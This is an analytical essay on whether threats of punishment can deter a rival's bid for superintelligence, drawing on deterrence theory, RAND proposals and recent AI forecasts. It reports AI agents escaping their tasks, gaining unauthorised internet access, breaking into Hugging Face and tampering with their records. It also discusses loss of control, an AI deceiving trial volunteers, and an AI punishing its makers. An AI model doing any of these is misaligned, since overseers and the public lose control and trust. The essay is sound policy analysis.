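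Fearon draws on the American analyst Edward Geist, whose book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) examines whether AI would make a disarming strike possible. According to Fearon, Geist argues that an attacker could not combine its sensor readings into a reliable enough picture of where the weapons are. The attacker lacks some of the information, and many moving targets and decoys may make the calculation too large for any computer, perhaps even a quantum one. Geist and Alvin Moon (2025) examine other limits that physics and computational complexity place on superintelligent machines.

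Results about computational difficulty often concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and approximate answers are sometimes much easier to find. An approximate map of a rival's submarines would be very useful in an ordinary naval war but less useful in a disarming strike, because one missed submarine could destroy several of the attacker's cities. So Geist's limits seem to matter most when mistakes would do the attacker the most harm.

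Fearon admits he has no answer to some imaginable powers, such as an AI that could control the minds of a country's generals. More importantly, most of his countermeasures take time, so his disagreement with Hendrycks and Khoja is partly about speed. A navy can't move missile submarines into a lake in a week, and a government may not know it needs decoys until its rival's sensors already work.

Judging the premise doesn't require settling every part of this dispute. A small remnant of a large arsenal might be enough, as in the earlier example of 50 surviving warheads. On present evidence, it is doubtful that a superintelligence bid would quickly bring the capacity of the United States, Russia or China below the 27 percent threshold. Small arsenals are easier to disarm, and most states have no nuclear weapons, so they would have to punish the winner by other means.

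### Sanctions, cyberattacks and allies

Cyberattacks may be the first means of punishment to fail, because AI can search for software flaws and repair them at machine speed, without new factories or imported materials. The winner might close the gaps its rivals had planned to use. Fearon thinks an AI that could find every hostile intrusion while disabling the enemy's networks would greatly help in conventional war.

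But the winner would still have old equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that power grids and water systems may run unpatched software for years or decades, because operators can't shut them down or the company that wrote the software no longer exists. They are worried about terrorists, but the same weakness would leave a superintelligent state's own grid open to attack by a weaker rival until engineers replaced the equipment.

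The ability to punish the winner economically would probably last longer. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. An embargo would not switch off the chips the winner already had, and an intelligence explosion might need no new ones if it came from better software alone. But the winner would need materials, machines and energy to build what its AI had designed. Sanctions could therefore do the most harm after the system is deployed but before its designs are used to build weapons and industries. If the winner later learned to make everything it needed at home, the other states would lose this means of punishment too.

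Success could also make sanctions more harmful to the states imposing them. Chan and colleagues expect that rapid AI progress could bring new medical cures many years early. Governments would find it hard to keep up an embargo against the only country that made a cure for a common cancer. Their banks and customs officers could still enforce the embargo, but their voters might oppose it.

Sanctions also depend on allies acting together. Chan and colleagues think someone with privileged or secret access to advanced systems might use them to persuade key decision-makers. Fearon finds it fanciful that AI could bring huge majorities to agree on whatever its owner wanted, and expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division. Division among its enemies may be enough for a state to avoid sanctions.

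Unlike a state, a company that obtained superintelligence would, at least at first, be subject to the government of the country where its data centres stood. That government would have police, courts and control of the electricity supply. It could arrest the company's directors or seize its computers on the day the system passed its tests. It might have much more trouble doing so a year later if the army and the tax office depended on that system.

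### Whether anyone would be willing

Even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, their survival may not make a threat to punish success credible. He argues mainly that a nuclear-armed state would remain very hard to conquer. A threat to use nuclear weapons against an invader is believable because the defender has so much to lose. Ellsberg's problem of suicidal threats makes it much harder to believe that a state would use them because a rival's laboratory has finished training a computer program.

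Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the result. This would help the loser of a race to superintelligence resist conquest, but the winner could make smaller demands, such as a fishing ground, then a trade concession, then a change of policy towards an ally. None of these would be worth a nuclear war, and the winner's wealth would grow in the meantime. With these salami tactics, the winner could gain a great deal without ever destroying its rivals' missiles.

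The loser may be more willing to punish if it expects the winner to destroy it. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, some governments might accept the risk of nuclear war to avoid a threat to their sovereignty. They seem most likely to do so while they still believe they can change the outcome.

Governments' beliefs about the technology could matter as much as its actual capabilities. Karl Mueller, who also contributed to the Kreps and colleagues collection, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers expect. *Against racing to AGI* raises the possibility that a state would undermine deterrence merely by appearing able to find its adversary's nuclear weapons. A winner might claim to have located every submarine, and its rivals would have no safe way to check. If they believed the claim, they might do nothing even though every submarine was still hidden.

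The winner's AI might estimate that a disarming strike had a 99 percent chance of success, but the winner couldn't be sure the estimate was right without a realistic test. A cautious leader might therefore still fear retaliation from weapons that the AI had correctly located.

### How quickly a lead could grow

The most careful attempt to measure whether AI progress is about to take off comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. In a simplified form, their condition is

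(return to research effort) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capability from more efficient algorithms) > 1.

The return to research effort is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Each has roughly tripled in a year, so this term is set at 1. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and the last term is estimated at about 6.5. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index must make AI research more than about 15 percent more productive.

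To estimate the actual figure, they compare two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded. A gain of 15 percent a point would have made the engineers about nine times as productive.

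On these figures, AI progress was not yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so the true figure would be even further below the threshold. But 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and they think the gain per point is rising. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

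Chan and 21 colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, look at what might happen after companies have fully automated AI research. They use estimates from three fields of AI in which research effort has produced more than enough progress to offset the growing difficulty of new discoveries. If that continued and nothing else got in the way, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

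Many obstacles could get in the way of a superintelligence bid. Experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and one large training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on several of these obstacles as mixed or missing. Cunningham and colleagues also point to politics, noting that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

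Forecasts differ widely too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 survey in which experts gave a median 20 percent chance, and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) 8 percent, that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references a November update by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose title includes "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". These forecasts concern when research might accelerate and don't measure how fast other states would lose the ability to retaliate.

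Faster AI research shortens the time before a more capable system exists, but it may do less to shorten the time between deployment and new weapons. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter for the economy. AI could improve very rapidly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but slowly at tasks that need experience of the physical world. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if it had to wait for experiments and specialised materials.

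Military organisations cause further delays. In Fearon's example, an AI has brilliant ideas for drone swarms, but somebody still has to build the factories, and the armed forces have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones. A superintelligence might help with these decisions, but people with conflicting interests would still have to agree to them.

### What a twelve-month response would find

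A simple calculation shows how much depends on speed. Suppose a threatener's capacity to punish halves every h months after its rival succeeds, and punishment takes t months to organise. The share left when it arrives is

s = 0.5^(t/h).

If the response takes 12 months and capacity halves every six, 25 percent remains, just below the 27 percent that the threat needed in the earlier model. If capacity halves every 24 months, 71 percent remains, which is more than enough for the threat to work.

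| Capacity halves every | Share left after 12 months | Longest delay that leaves 27 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6% | 5.7 months |
| 6 months | 25% | 11.4 months |
| 12 months | 50% | 22.9 months |
| 24 months | 71% | 45.8 months |

The 27 percent threshold assumes that punishment is certain. If the will to punish falls along with the capacity, the threshold under the earlier model is about 54 percent. Only the 24-month case, of the four, meets that threshold after a year.

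Nobody has measured h, and it probably differs between kinds of punishment. A state's ability to hack the winner might halve in weeks, while its ability to withhold raw materials might hardly change for years. The delay also varies, since a submarine can fire within minutes of an order, but the coalition that expelled Iraq from Kuwait took about seven months. With a halving time of six months, a coalition that slow would have about 45 percent of its original capacity left.

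How much capacity a threatener has left also depends on when it starts to organise. Suppose organising takes a year, and capacity halves every six months from the time the first new weapons appear, six months after the system is deployed. A threatener that started at deployment would still have half its capacity when it was ready to act, while one that waited until the weapons appeared would have a quarter.

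In practice, a threatener might lose its means to punish in sudden steps. Its missile submarines could remain safe while the winner was building a network of sensors, then become vulnerable in the week the network was switched on. The threatener might still be able to punish in the eleventh month but have no means left in the twelfth. If it assumed a smooth decline, it could wrongly conclude that it had time to wait.

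### If the system escapes its makers

A bid can also end with a system that nobody controls. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI that could fully build its own successors might increase this risk. Hendrycks and colleagues call loss of control highly likely if people start a "full-throttle" intelligence explosion with today's safeguards.

In this case, the disaster does the bidder far more harm than its rivals could add. Suppose, with Tan's payoffs and the numbers used above, that the system has an even chance of escaping and that each side would lose 300 if it did. The leader then expects −110 and the follower −150, so each side would rather lead, by a margin of 40. Now suppose other states threaten to inflict a further 100 on the leader after an escape, but could do so in only one disaster out of ten. The threat lowers the leader's expected payoff by only 5 and the margin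 to 35, so each side would still rather lead, even though all the states involved expect to lose more than they gain.

The disaster can deter a state that thinks its rivals will hold back. If nobody else deploys, waiting is worth zero, which is much better than −110. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which states choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of being first. A state that trusts its rivals not to race therefore has good reason to stop, even without a threat of punishment.

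A leader that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has a stronger incentive to go first. Suppose it gives itself a 60 percent chance of keeping control and its rival only 50 percent. Its margin in favour of going first rises from 40 to 80, mostly because it believes it is saving the world from a more careless competitor. Tan calls this part of the increase the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the disaster.

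Smaller escapes, by contrast, leave in place the institutions that could punish them. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately began to coordinate through a makeshift message board. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information and tried to tamper with their own records. Courts and regulators could still act against OpenAI afterwards.

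## Making punishment survive the rival's success

A state can keep threatening to punish a rival's success if it ensures that it will still be able and willing to punish afterwards. To strengthen its will, it can give up in advance the option of doing nothing. To protect its capacity, it can harden its forces and economy, or rely on punishers that the rival's success would not harm.

### Giving up the choice

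A commitment device is an arrangement that penalizes or prevents going back on a threat or promise. A general who burns the bridge behind his army can no longer retreat, so the enemy has to expect a fight. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) credits Schelling and other theorists of conflict with noticing that a threatener may benefit from having fewer options, being irrational or lacking information. A hot-tempered leader may take revenge without considering the harm to himself. A commander who is out of radio contact can't hear an offer to settle, so the enemy can't use one to stop him.

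Other devices leave a state free not to punish but make that choice worse for it. Suppose that punishing a victorious rival would leave the state 40 worse off than accepting the result. If it has deposited 50 with a neutral bank and will lose the money unless it punishes, punishing becomes the better choice. Governments usually rely on something less tangible, such as a public pledge.

If the rival may become dominant, the commitment device has to keep working after the rival wins. The winner could seize the bank, or repay the state the 50 it forfeits by not retaliating. If the commitment is a law that requires retaliation, the loser's parliament can repeal it, and the winner would probably make repeal its first demand. A burned bridge is a firmer commitment because nobody can rebuild it in time.

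A threatener can also hand the decision to someone or something else. Kavka mentions people who are well known to be eager to punish the offence, and machines programmed to retaliate. The Soviet Perimeter system combined duty officers with a machine. Kavka also includes the threatener's own future self, if the threatener could turn itself into someone who would want revenge.

### Intending a pointless retaliation

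If a state can't bind itself in advance to retaliate, it has to rely on a sincere intention to do so. Philosophers disagree about whether a reasonable person can form such an intention.

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) retells Kavka's best-known illustration, a puzzle about a toxin. A wealthy scholar offers someone a million dollars for sincerely intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin causes a day of misery but no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at detecting intentions, and he pays at midnight, whether or not the person later drinks. By morning the money has already been paid, so drinking would bring only the misery. Kavka thinks it would be irrational to drink. But anyone who knows this at midnight will have trouble sincerely intending to drink, and so trouble earning the million.

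The 1978 article describes a nuclear power in a similar position. The country believes that only a sincere threat to retaliate will prevent an attack, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. If it were attacked anyway, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, delay the world's recovery and perhaps add enough fallout to destroy the human race.

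Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. The intention influences the rival even if nobody acts on it, and if it works, there is never an occasion to act on it. But a rational and morally good leader can't form this intention just by resolving to, because he knows he would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. He would first have to make himself worse, for instance through re-education that left him caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka thinks it could be morally right for him to try this.

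The philosopher David Gauthier, by contrast, argued in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) that if it was rational to adopt the intention, it is also rational to carry it out. Suppose that a state would lose 100 in an attack and another 50 by retaliating. Without a threat, it faces a 50 percent chance of attack over the next ten years, so it expects to lose 50. A sincere intention to retaliate cuts the chance to 10 percent and the expected loss to 0.1 × 150 = 15, so the intention is worth having. After an attack, however, retaliating would raise the state's loss from 100 to 150.

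In Gauthier's view, the state should still retaliate, provided it is in the situation it considered when it adopted the policy. It chose this policy knowing that deterrence might fail. A state that was going to recalculate after the attack could not have intended to retaliate, and would have faced the 50 percent chance.

The American philosopher David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, objected that Gauthier had treated forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating as a single act. Lewis saw nothing inconsistent in approving of the first and condemning the second. He wrote that, sadly, the right act may cause the wrong one if deterrence fails.

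In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) discusses an objection by Mark Vorobej that accepts more of Gauthier's reasoning. Even if a state should act on whatever policy is best for it, the best policy changes once the attack has happened. Before the attack, a policy of retaliating lowers the expected loss from 50 to 15. After the attack, it can no longer deter anyone, and it leads to a loss 50 greater than a policy of restraint would. Gauthier could answer that it is advantageous to be the kind of agent who stands by old policies, but MacIntosh points out that this advantage also disappears after the attack.

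MacIntosh thinks retaliation can be rational for another reason. If wanting to retaliate would protect the state, the state has reason to acquire that desire, and once it has the desire, retaliating satisfies it. This resembles Kavka's self-corruption and has the same practical difficulty, since a government can't easily make itself want revenge.

By 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind. He compared threats with assurances, using two farmers who share a lane. One stops helping with repairs, and the other threatens to let the lane fall apart. If the threat fails and the threatener carries it out, he ends up worse off than if he had never made it. But a farmer who promises to return a neighbour's help with the harvest, and does so, is still better off than if he had harvested alone. Gauthier now thought that someone whose threat fails has learned that making it was a mistake, and that carrying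 it out would mean ignoring this.

Gauthier made an exception for general policies. A firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts its prices may lose money once but gain overall. Suppose a policy of threats earns 10 on each of nine occasions and costs 30 when the tenth threat fails. The firm is still 60 ahead, so it can rationally carry out the failed threat. If the failure cost 500, the firm would be 410 behind and would regret adopting the policy. Gauthier calls a threat "apocalyptic" if carrying it out would bring utter disaster on the threatener, and he concludes that no rational agent can knowingly and sincerely make one.

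A threat of nuclear war over a rival's superintelligence would normally be apocalyptic in this sense, but a threat to stop selling the rival machine tools would not. A state that imposed such sanctions for every breach of an AI agreement could defend them as part of a worthwhile policy. Carrying out a punishment is also less puzzling if the loser expects the winner to destroy it anyway. If the punishment would also deprive the winner of its prize, say by wrecking its data centres, it has a purpose beyond revenge.

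Deterrence depends on what the rival expects the threatener to do, and irrational retaliation is just as destructive as rational retaliation. Lewis doubted that the philosophers' paradox had anything to do with actual American deterrence. He pointed out that a country can also deter by leaving its response uncertain or by making its enemy fear uncontrolled rage. He also thought vengefulness was inseparable from love of country, which suggests that many leaders would want revenge without any re-education. A threat based on anger may therefore be easier to believe than one based on Gauthier's original argument, though anger is also harder to control.

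### Reputation when defeat is final

In ordinary disputes, a state may carry out a punishment that also harms itself so that others believe its next threat, but it has less reason to do so if it expects to make no more threats.

In Gauthier's harvest story, one farmer's crops ripen next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would gain by harvesting the two fields together. But the first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, where he will never meet anyone from the district again. Once he has received help, he has no selfish reason to return it. His neighbour knows this, so each harvests alone.

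The same reasoning applies to punishment, and a small calculation shows how quickly the incentive fades. Suppose that punishing a rival would cost a state 40, and that a reputation for punishing is worth 10 in each later year in which the state is still independent. If δ is its chance of staying independent from one year to the next, the reputation is worth

10δ/(1 − δ).

After the loss of a small island, δ might be 0.99. The reputation is then worth 990, and the state gains far more than it loses by punishing. At δ = 0.8, the reputation is worth 40, and the state breaks even. If the state expects the winner to absorb it within a year or two, δ might be 0.5. The reputation is then worth only 10, which is less than the state loses by punishing.

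A rival can work this out beforehand, so it should interpret the state's record carefully. If the state punished earlier offences to protect its reputation, that doesn't show it would punish when it had no reputation left to protect. Past punishment is better evidence if the state had nothing to gain from it, because that suggests a vengeful character. The police in Conrad's novel made a similar judgment about the chemist with the detonator.

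Other states may still care about their reputations. If the winner dominates one country but leaves that country's allies independent, the allies will have later disputes with other powers, and those powers will notice whether the allies kept their word.

### Two plans for protecting the capacity

Two recent proposals from the RAND Corporation are about surviving a rival's progress in AI. In one, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry about an all-out race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), driven by the belief that the first state to get there will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to deter conflict without disrupting American progress, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's fast-changing AI weapons. The strategy aims to avoid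 disaster however the race goes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

The other proposal is Resilient Equilibrium, which Mazarr describes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would show restraint in using new capabilities. Each would collect better intelligence on the other and keep up its investment in AI, so that neither fell decisively behind. Above all, each would prepare its society for AI-driven attacks and accidents.

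Mazarr takes his model from the Cold War. In his view, peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, and he wants states to preserve that ability "across a wide range of tools". Frelinger and Mueller also draw on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry.

| Measure | What it would protect, and from what | Bearing on deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, dispersing and hardening AI systems (both proposals favour resilience here; the methods are Mazarr's) | Data centres and networks, from sabotage or a first strike | The victim keeps its own AI for its defence and its reply |
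| Countering AI weapons (Frelinger and Mueller) | Armed forces, from a rival's new capabilities | Retaliation stays possible and aggression is less likely to succeed |
| Keeping pace in AI (Mazarr) | The balance of power, from a decisive lead | The rival's success removes less of the capacity to punish |
| Preparing society (Mazarr) | Power supplies, computer networks and emergency services, from attack or accident | The threatener can better endure the winner's reply, so its will is stronger |
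| Better intelligence (Mazarr) | Leaders, from surprise and from blaming the wrong party | The threatener knows whom to punish |
| Promises of restraint (Mazarr) | Each side's AI projects, from a preventive attack | Less pressure to strike first, but no added threat of punishment |

Both plans would punish a rival for attacking or attempting domination, not for obtaining superintelligence. This makes the threat easier to believe, but it leaves the rival free to finish its system and then use salami tactics, a series of moves each too small to trigger punishment.

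Both plans could still make a bid less attractive by reducing the value of winning. If better defences cut the prize in the earlier model from 100 to 60, the share of expected punishing power that the threatener must keep falls from about 27 percent to about 13 percent. At a prize of 20, the bid only breaks even, so no punishment is needed. This effect is denial rather than punishment, and it would help even if nobody were willing to retaliate.

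The plans would work best if progress were slow. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", earlier in some fields than in others, and he thinks many of its advantages will take years to turn into products and weapons. If he is right, a state can repair each weakness as it appears. If AI research accelerates sharply, as Chan and colleagues think possible, a state would have to finish its repairs before it knew which weapons to defend against. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold could change his assessment, and that leaders who expected a sudden advantage might act dangerously even if they were wrong.

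His measures may also undermine each other. American transparency will hardly reassure China if the United States is also hiding its data centres, and American intelligence will have a harder job if China hides its own. States could partly avoid this by revealing what their systems can do while concealing where the computers are, as navies do when they announce submarine patrols but not the boats' positions.

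### Punishers whom the bid leaves alone

A threatener can rely on others to carry out some of the punishment. For example, ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Even if the rival's new weapons could disable American missiles, the Dutch government could still refuse to let ASML service the rival's machines.

Several possible punishers are harder to stop than one. Suppose five countries could each impose a serious embargo, and each has a 30 percent chance of doing so. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would act is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. In practice they would watch each other, and each might leave the expense to the other four. The winner could also offer every government a private deal, so the real chance could be much lower.

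Allies with nuclear weapons add to the capacity for punishment that survives, but the French doubts that Schelling heard about American protection apply to them too, because an ally that has not been attacked has more to lose by retaliating than the victim does. Allies also don't help when the threat is triggered by a complete decisive strategic advantage, since a rival with that advantage can by definition overcome them as well. They matter when the rival gains a lesser advantage, or in the months before it gains a complete one.

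The bidder's own institutions are unusual among possible punishers because a successful bid makes their country stronger. A domestic court could imprison officials who had broken a treaty to build the system, and could do so without weapons. Unlike most sanctions, this punishment also falls on the people who make the decision.

But a country that has just become dominant is unlikely to imprison the people who made it dominant. Argentina punished members of the junta that invaded the Falklands. In 1986 a military tribunal sentenced the junta's leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, to 12 years in prison for his conduct of the war, which he had lost. He would probably not have received that sentence if he had kept the islands. Institutions that punish failure will deter leaders who doubt their bid for dominance will succeed, but not those who are confident. If the system also lets a president escape elections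 or ignore the courts, a successful bid would leave these institutions unable to punish them.

A company that races against its own government's wishes has more reason to worry about punishment, because the police could still arrest its directors soon after it succeeded. But the threat is weaker if the government expects to share the gains.

### An enforcer that success creates

The rival's success might also create a new punisher, the AI itself. In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, the AI policy researcher David Manheim (2026) proposes a widely endorsed public agreement that anyone who breaks the rules on developing superintelligence should suffer a penalty greater than the advantage gained. Governments and companies would negotiate the rules in a separate process. The agreement would guide both people and the future AI in how to treat rule-breakers.

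Manheim reasons that a superintelligence with roughly human values would understand treachery. If it learned that its makers had broken a broadly supported agreement, it might punish them or refuse to reward them. The makers would know this before they started. If the agreement were famous enough, they would find it nearly impossible to hide from the system, because its training text would be full of references to it.

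In most of the cases so far, the threatener's power to punish shrinks as the rival succeeds, but here it would grow, because a more capable system could enforce the agreement better. Manheim claims only that this should shift incentives at least marginally, not that it would make the world safe.

In the earlier model, the expected penalty after success had to reach 80 to deter a bid for a prize of 100. A penalty of 120, a fifth more than the gain, deters a bidder only if they think the system is at least 67 percent likely to impose it. If they put the chance at 10 percent, the penalty must be at least 800. So a penalty somewhat larger than the gain is enough only if enforcement is likely.

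Enforcement depends on several things about the system:

- It has to learn of the agreement, believe that most people support it, and find out that its makers broke it. They might filter its training data or give it a false account of events.
- Its values must favour punishing treachery. A kind system might prefer mercy, and it would face Kavka's problem if it asked what punishing would achieve after the bid had already succeeded.
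- It must be free to act against its makers. If they can retrain it or switch it off, they can remove the enforcer.
- It must punish the right people, without harming the citizens of a country whose leaders cheated.

Manheim recognises that a system might serve only the people who built or run it, and disregard earlier commitments. He replies that building one would be disastrous for its creators too, because it would not be trustworthy. This is persuasive for a system that respects no commitments, but less so for one that faithfully obeys its owner and ignores promises to everybody else. Governments have long relied on soldiers who would break an enemy's rules but not their own side's, and a state racing for dominance would probably want an AI that behaves the same way.

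The proposal could even encourage such systems, because a bidder who feared punishment by an independent-minded AI would have an extra reason to make it obedient. It is also in tension with efforts to keep AI under human control, since an AI able to judge and punish its makers might do so for bad reasons.

The agreement would take little to make, though, and it might influence people before any superintelligence existed. Engineers who thought their work was treacherous might quit or report it. The threat to the bidder would then come from people, whose values and powers are easier to predict than a superintelligence's.

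### Automatic retaliation on an AI milestone

States could instead try to remove the doubt about will by using a machine, the other agent on Kavka's list. They might program an embargo, a cyberattack or a missile launch to begin when a rival's AI crossed some threshold. The punishment would then not depend on a person who might lose their nerve, or whom the rival could bribe or frighten.

It would need a signal to detect, and a computer program that has just become superhuman produces nothing like the flash, shock wave and radiation of a nuclear explosion. Outsiders can estimate a data centre's size from its electricity use, but this reveals little about what its software can do. Test scores are better evidence of ability, but the owner can keep them secret. New weapons would be much clearer evidence, but a threatener that waited for them might respond too late.

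Even well-informed people may disagree about whether a system deserves a drastic response. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise on the US-China race in which participants debated how a Chinese lead in reaching AGI would endanger American security. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether developing AGI gave its owner a durable advantage, and their own views on this affected how seriously they considered responses that might destabilise relations with China. A machine would have to apply a fixed answer to a question the participants were still debating.

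False alarms are an old problem for automatic systems. *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960) mentions hints from Khrushchev and his colleagues that seagulls or meteors might look like aircraft or missiles on a radar screen. A system for detecting AI projects could misclassify an ordinary data centre as a secret project, or be triggered by a company's exaggerated claims about its product.

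Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that the rival crosses the threshold. The detector catches 90 percent of crossings, and in a year without one it has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm. The yearly chance of a correct alarm is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, and the chance of a false one is 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049, so nearly three alarms in four would be false. If the machine required two such detectors to agree, about 87 percent of alarms would be correct, but it would miss 19 percent of crossings. These figures assume that the detectors' errors are independent, which they wouldn't be if both relied on the same spy.

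These errors can do more harm than the threat prevents. In the example used for Gauthier's argument, a sincere threat reduced the state's expected loss over ten years from 50 to 15. If false alarms occur at a rate of 5 percent a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 40 percent. If each would start a war in which the state loses 150, its expected loss from false alarms alone is about 60, more than the 50 it would expect to lose with no threat. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a rival that may be punished even if it holds back has less reason to hold back.

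Even if the alarm were correct, deterrence would already have failed. Punishing the rival would not undo its discovery, and most of the victims of a nuclear reply would have had no say in the project. Lewis made this point about Soviet citizens, whom he regarded as victims of their own rulers. A human commander could decide at the last moment that the slaughter was useless. A machine that allowed this decision would bring back the doubt about the threatener's will to retaliate that it was built to remove.

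Automatic punishment makes more sense when it is mild and reversible. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included such a mechanism. If a party complained of serious violations, the earlier United Nations sanctions would return automatically after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. The delay left time to correct a mistake.

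Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned in September. The threat of their return had not stopped Iran from exceeding the agreement's limits after the United States abandoned it in 2018. Russia and China refused to recognise the renewed sanctions, so even an automatic penalty depended on governments willing to enforce it.

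## Threatening the attempt instead of the outcome

A state that expects a rival's success to weaken it can threaten to respond to the attempt, while it still has its full strength, by punishing it, stopping it, or both. It then doesn't have to worry about what the rival's success would do to its missiles or its will to use them. But it has to learn of the attempt in time, and it may have to risk a war over something that hasn't yet hurt anybody.

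### Treason and near misses

Criminal law has long had to deal with offenders who could escape punishment by succeeding. England's Treason Act 1351, parts of which are still in force, makes it treason to "compass or imagine" the king's death, so a plotter is guilty before anybody attacks the king. The timing matters because a usurper who wins can appoint the judges. Henry Tudor went further after his army killed Richard III at Bosworth on August 22, 1485. He dated his reign from August 21, which made the men who had fought for Richard traitors.

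The men who had Charles I beheaded in 1649 were safe for eleven years because their side ran the country. After the monarchy returned in 1660, courts convicted many of those still alive of imagining the king's death and treated the beheading as proof.

The act requires an "open deed", such as gathering weapons or writing to accomplices, and doesn't punish thoughts alone. Without that requirement, a king could hang anyone he suspected. A threat against attempts to build superintelligence also needs visible deeds to act on, but these are mostly buying chips and building data centres, which companies also do for ordinary reasons.

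A related problem arises in tort law, since nobody could collect damages after a big enough catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could plausibly have been much worse. In one of his examples, an AI system running a drug trial fails to recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. The participants could sue for their injuries, and the punitive damages would reflect the danger of having released a system that behaves like this.

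The damages could be enormous. Suppose releasing a system carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm, none of which anyone could compensate, and a 1-in-100 chance of a limited accident from the same defect. The expected uncompensated harm is $1 billion. To make the company bear it, courts would have to add $100 billion to the damages for each limited accident. Few companies could pay that, and Weil also wants developers to carry liability insurance. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so the rules would have to change. The proposal also depends on near misses, because a bid that goes smoothly until its owner is dominant would never come before a court.

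### How much the threat has to do

In the earlier model, a bid costs the rival 10 and has an even chance of winning a prize of 100, so without a threat it is worth 40. If the threatener punishes only success, the rival must expect a penalty of 80 for succeeding, since half of all bids fail and go unpunished. If it punishes attempts whether or not they succeed, an expected penalty of 40 is enough. With full punishment worth 300, the threatener has to punish only about 13 percent of attempts, compared with about 27 percent of successes, and it still has its full capacity when it does so. However, if it notices only half of all attempts in time, it has to punish about 27 percent of those it notices.

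The threatener can also try to stop the bid. If this is the only deterrent, it must work 80 percent of the time. The rival would then give up 10 for a one-in-ten chance at a prize of 100, which only breaks even. If stopping works half the time, the bid is still worth 15 to the rival, and a penalty of 30 imposed on half of all attempts reduces that to zero.

| Share of bids stopped | Value of a bid for a prize of 100 | Penalty needed on half of all attempts | Value of a bid for a prize of 1,000 | Penalty needed on half of all attempts |
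|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 80 | 490 | 980 |
| 50% | 15 | 30 | 240 | 480 |
| 80% | 0 | None | 90 | 180 |
| 98% | −9 | None | 0 | None |

In general, the threatener must stop a share of bids equal to 1 − c/(pV), where c is the cost of the bid, p is its chance of success if nobody interferes, and V is the value of the prize. A state that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance will put V very high, so stopping four bids in five will be far from enough.

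### When a threat of war deters arming

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro modelled threats of this kind in *Known Unknowns* (2014). Fearon's and Powell's models of preventive war take the shift in power as given, but Debs and Monteiro point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to build weapons, which a threat can influence.

In their model, a state first chooses whether to arm. Its adversary may or may not detect this, and then chooses whether to attack before the weapons are ready. If nobody attacks, the balance of power shifts and the armed state can demand more.

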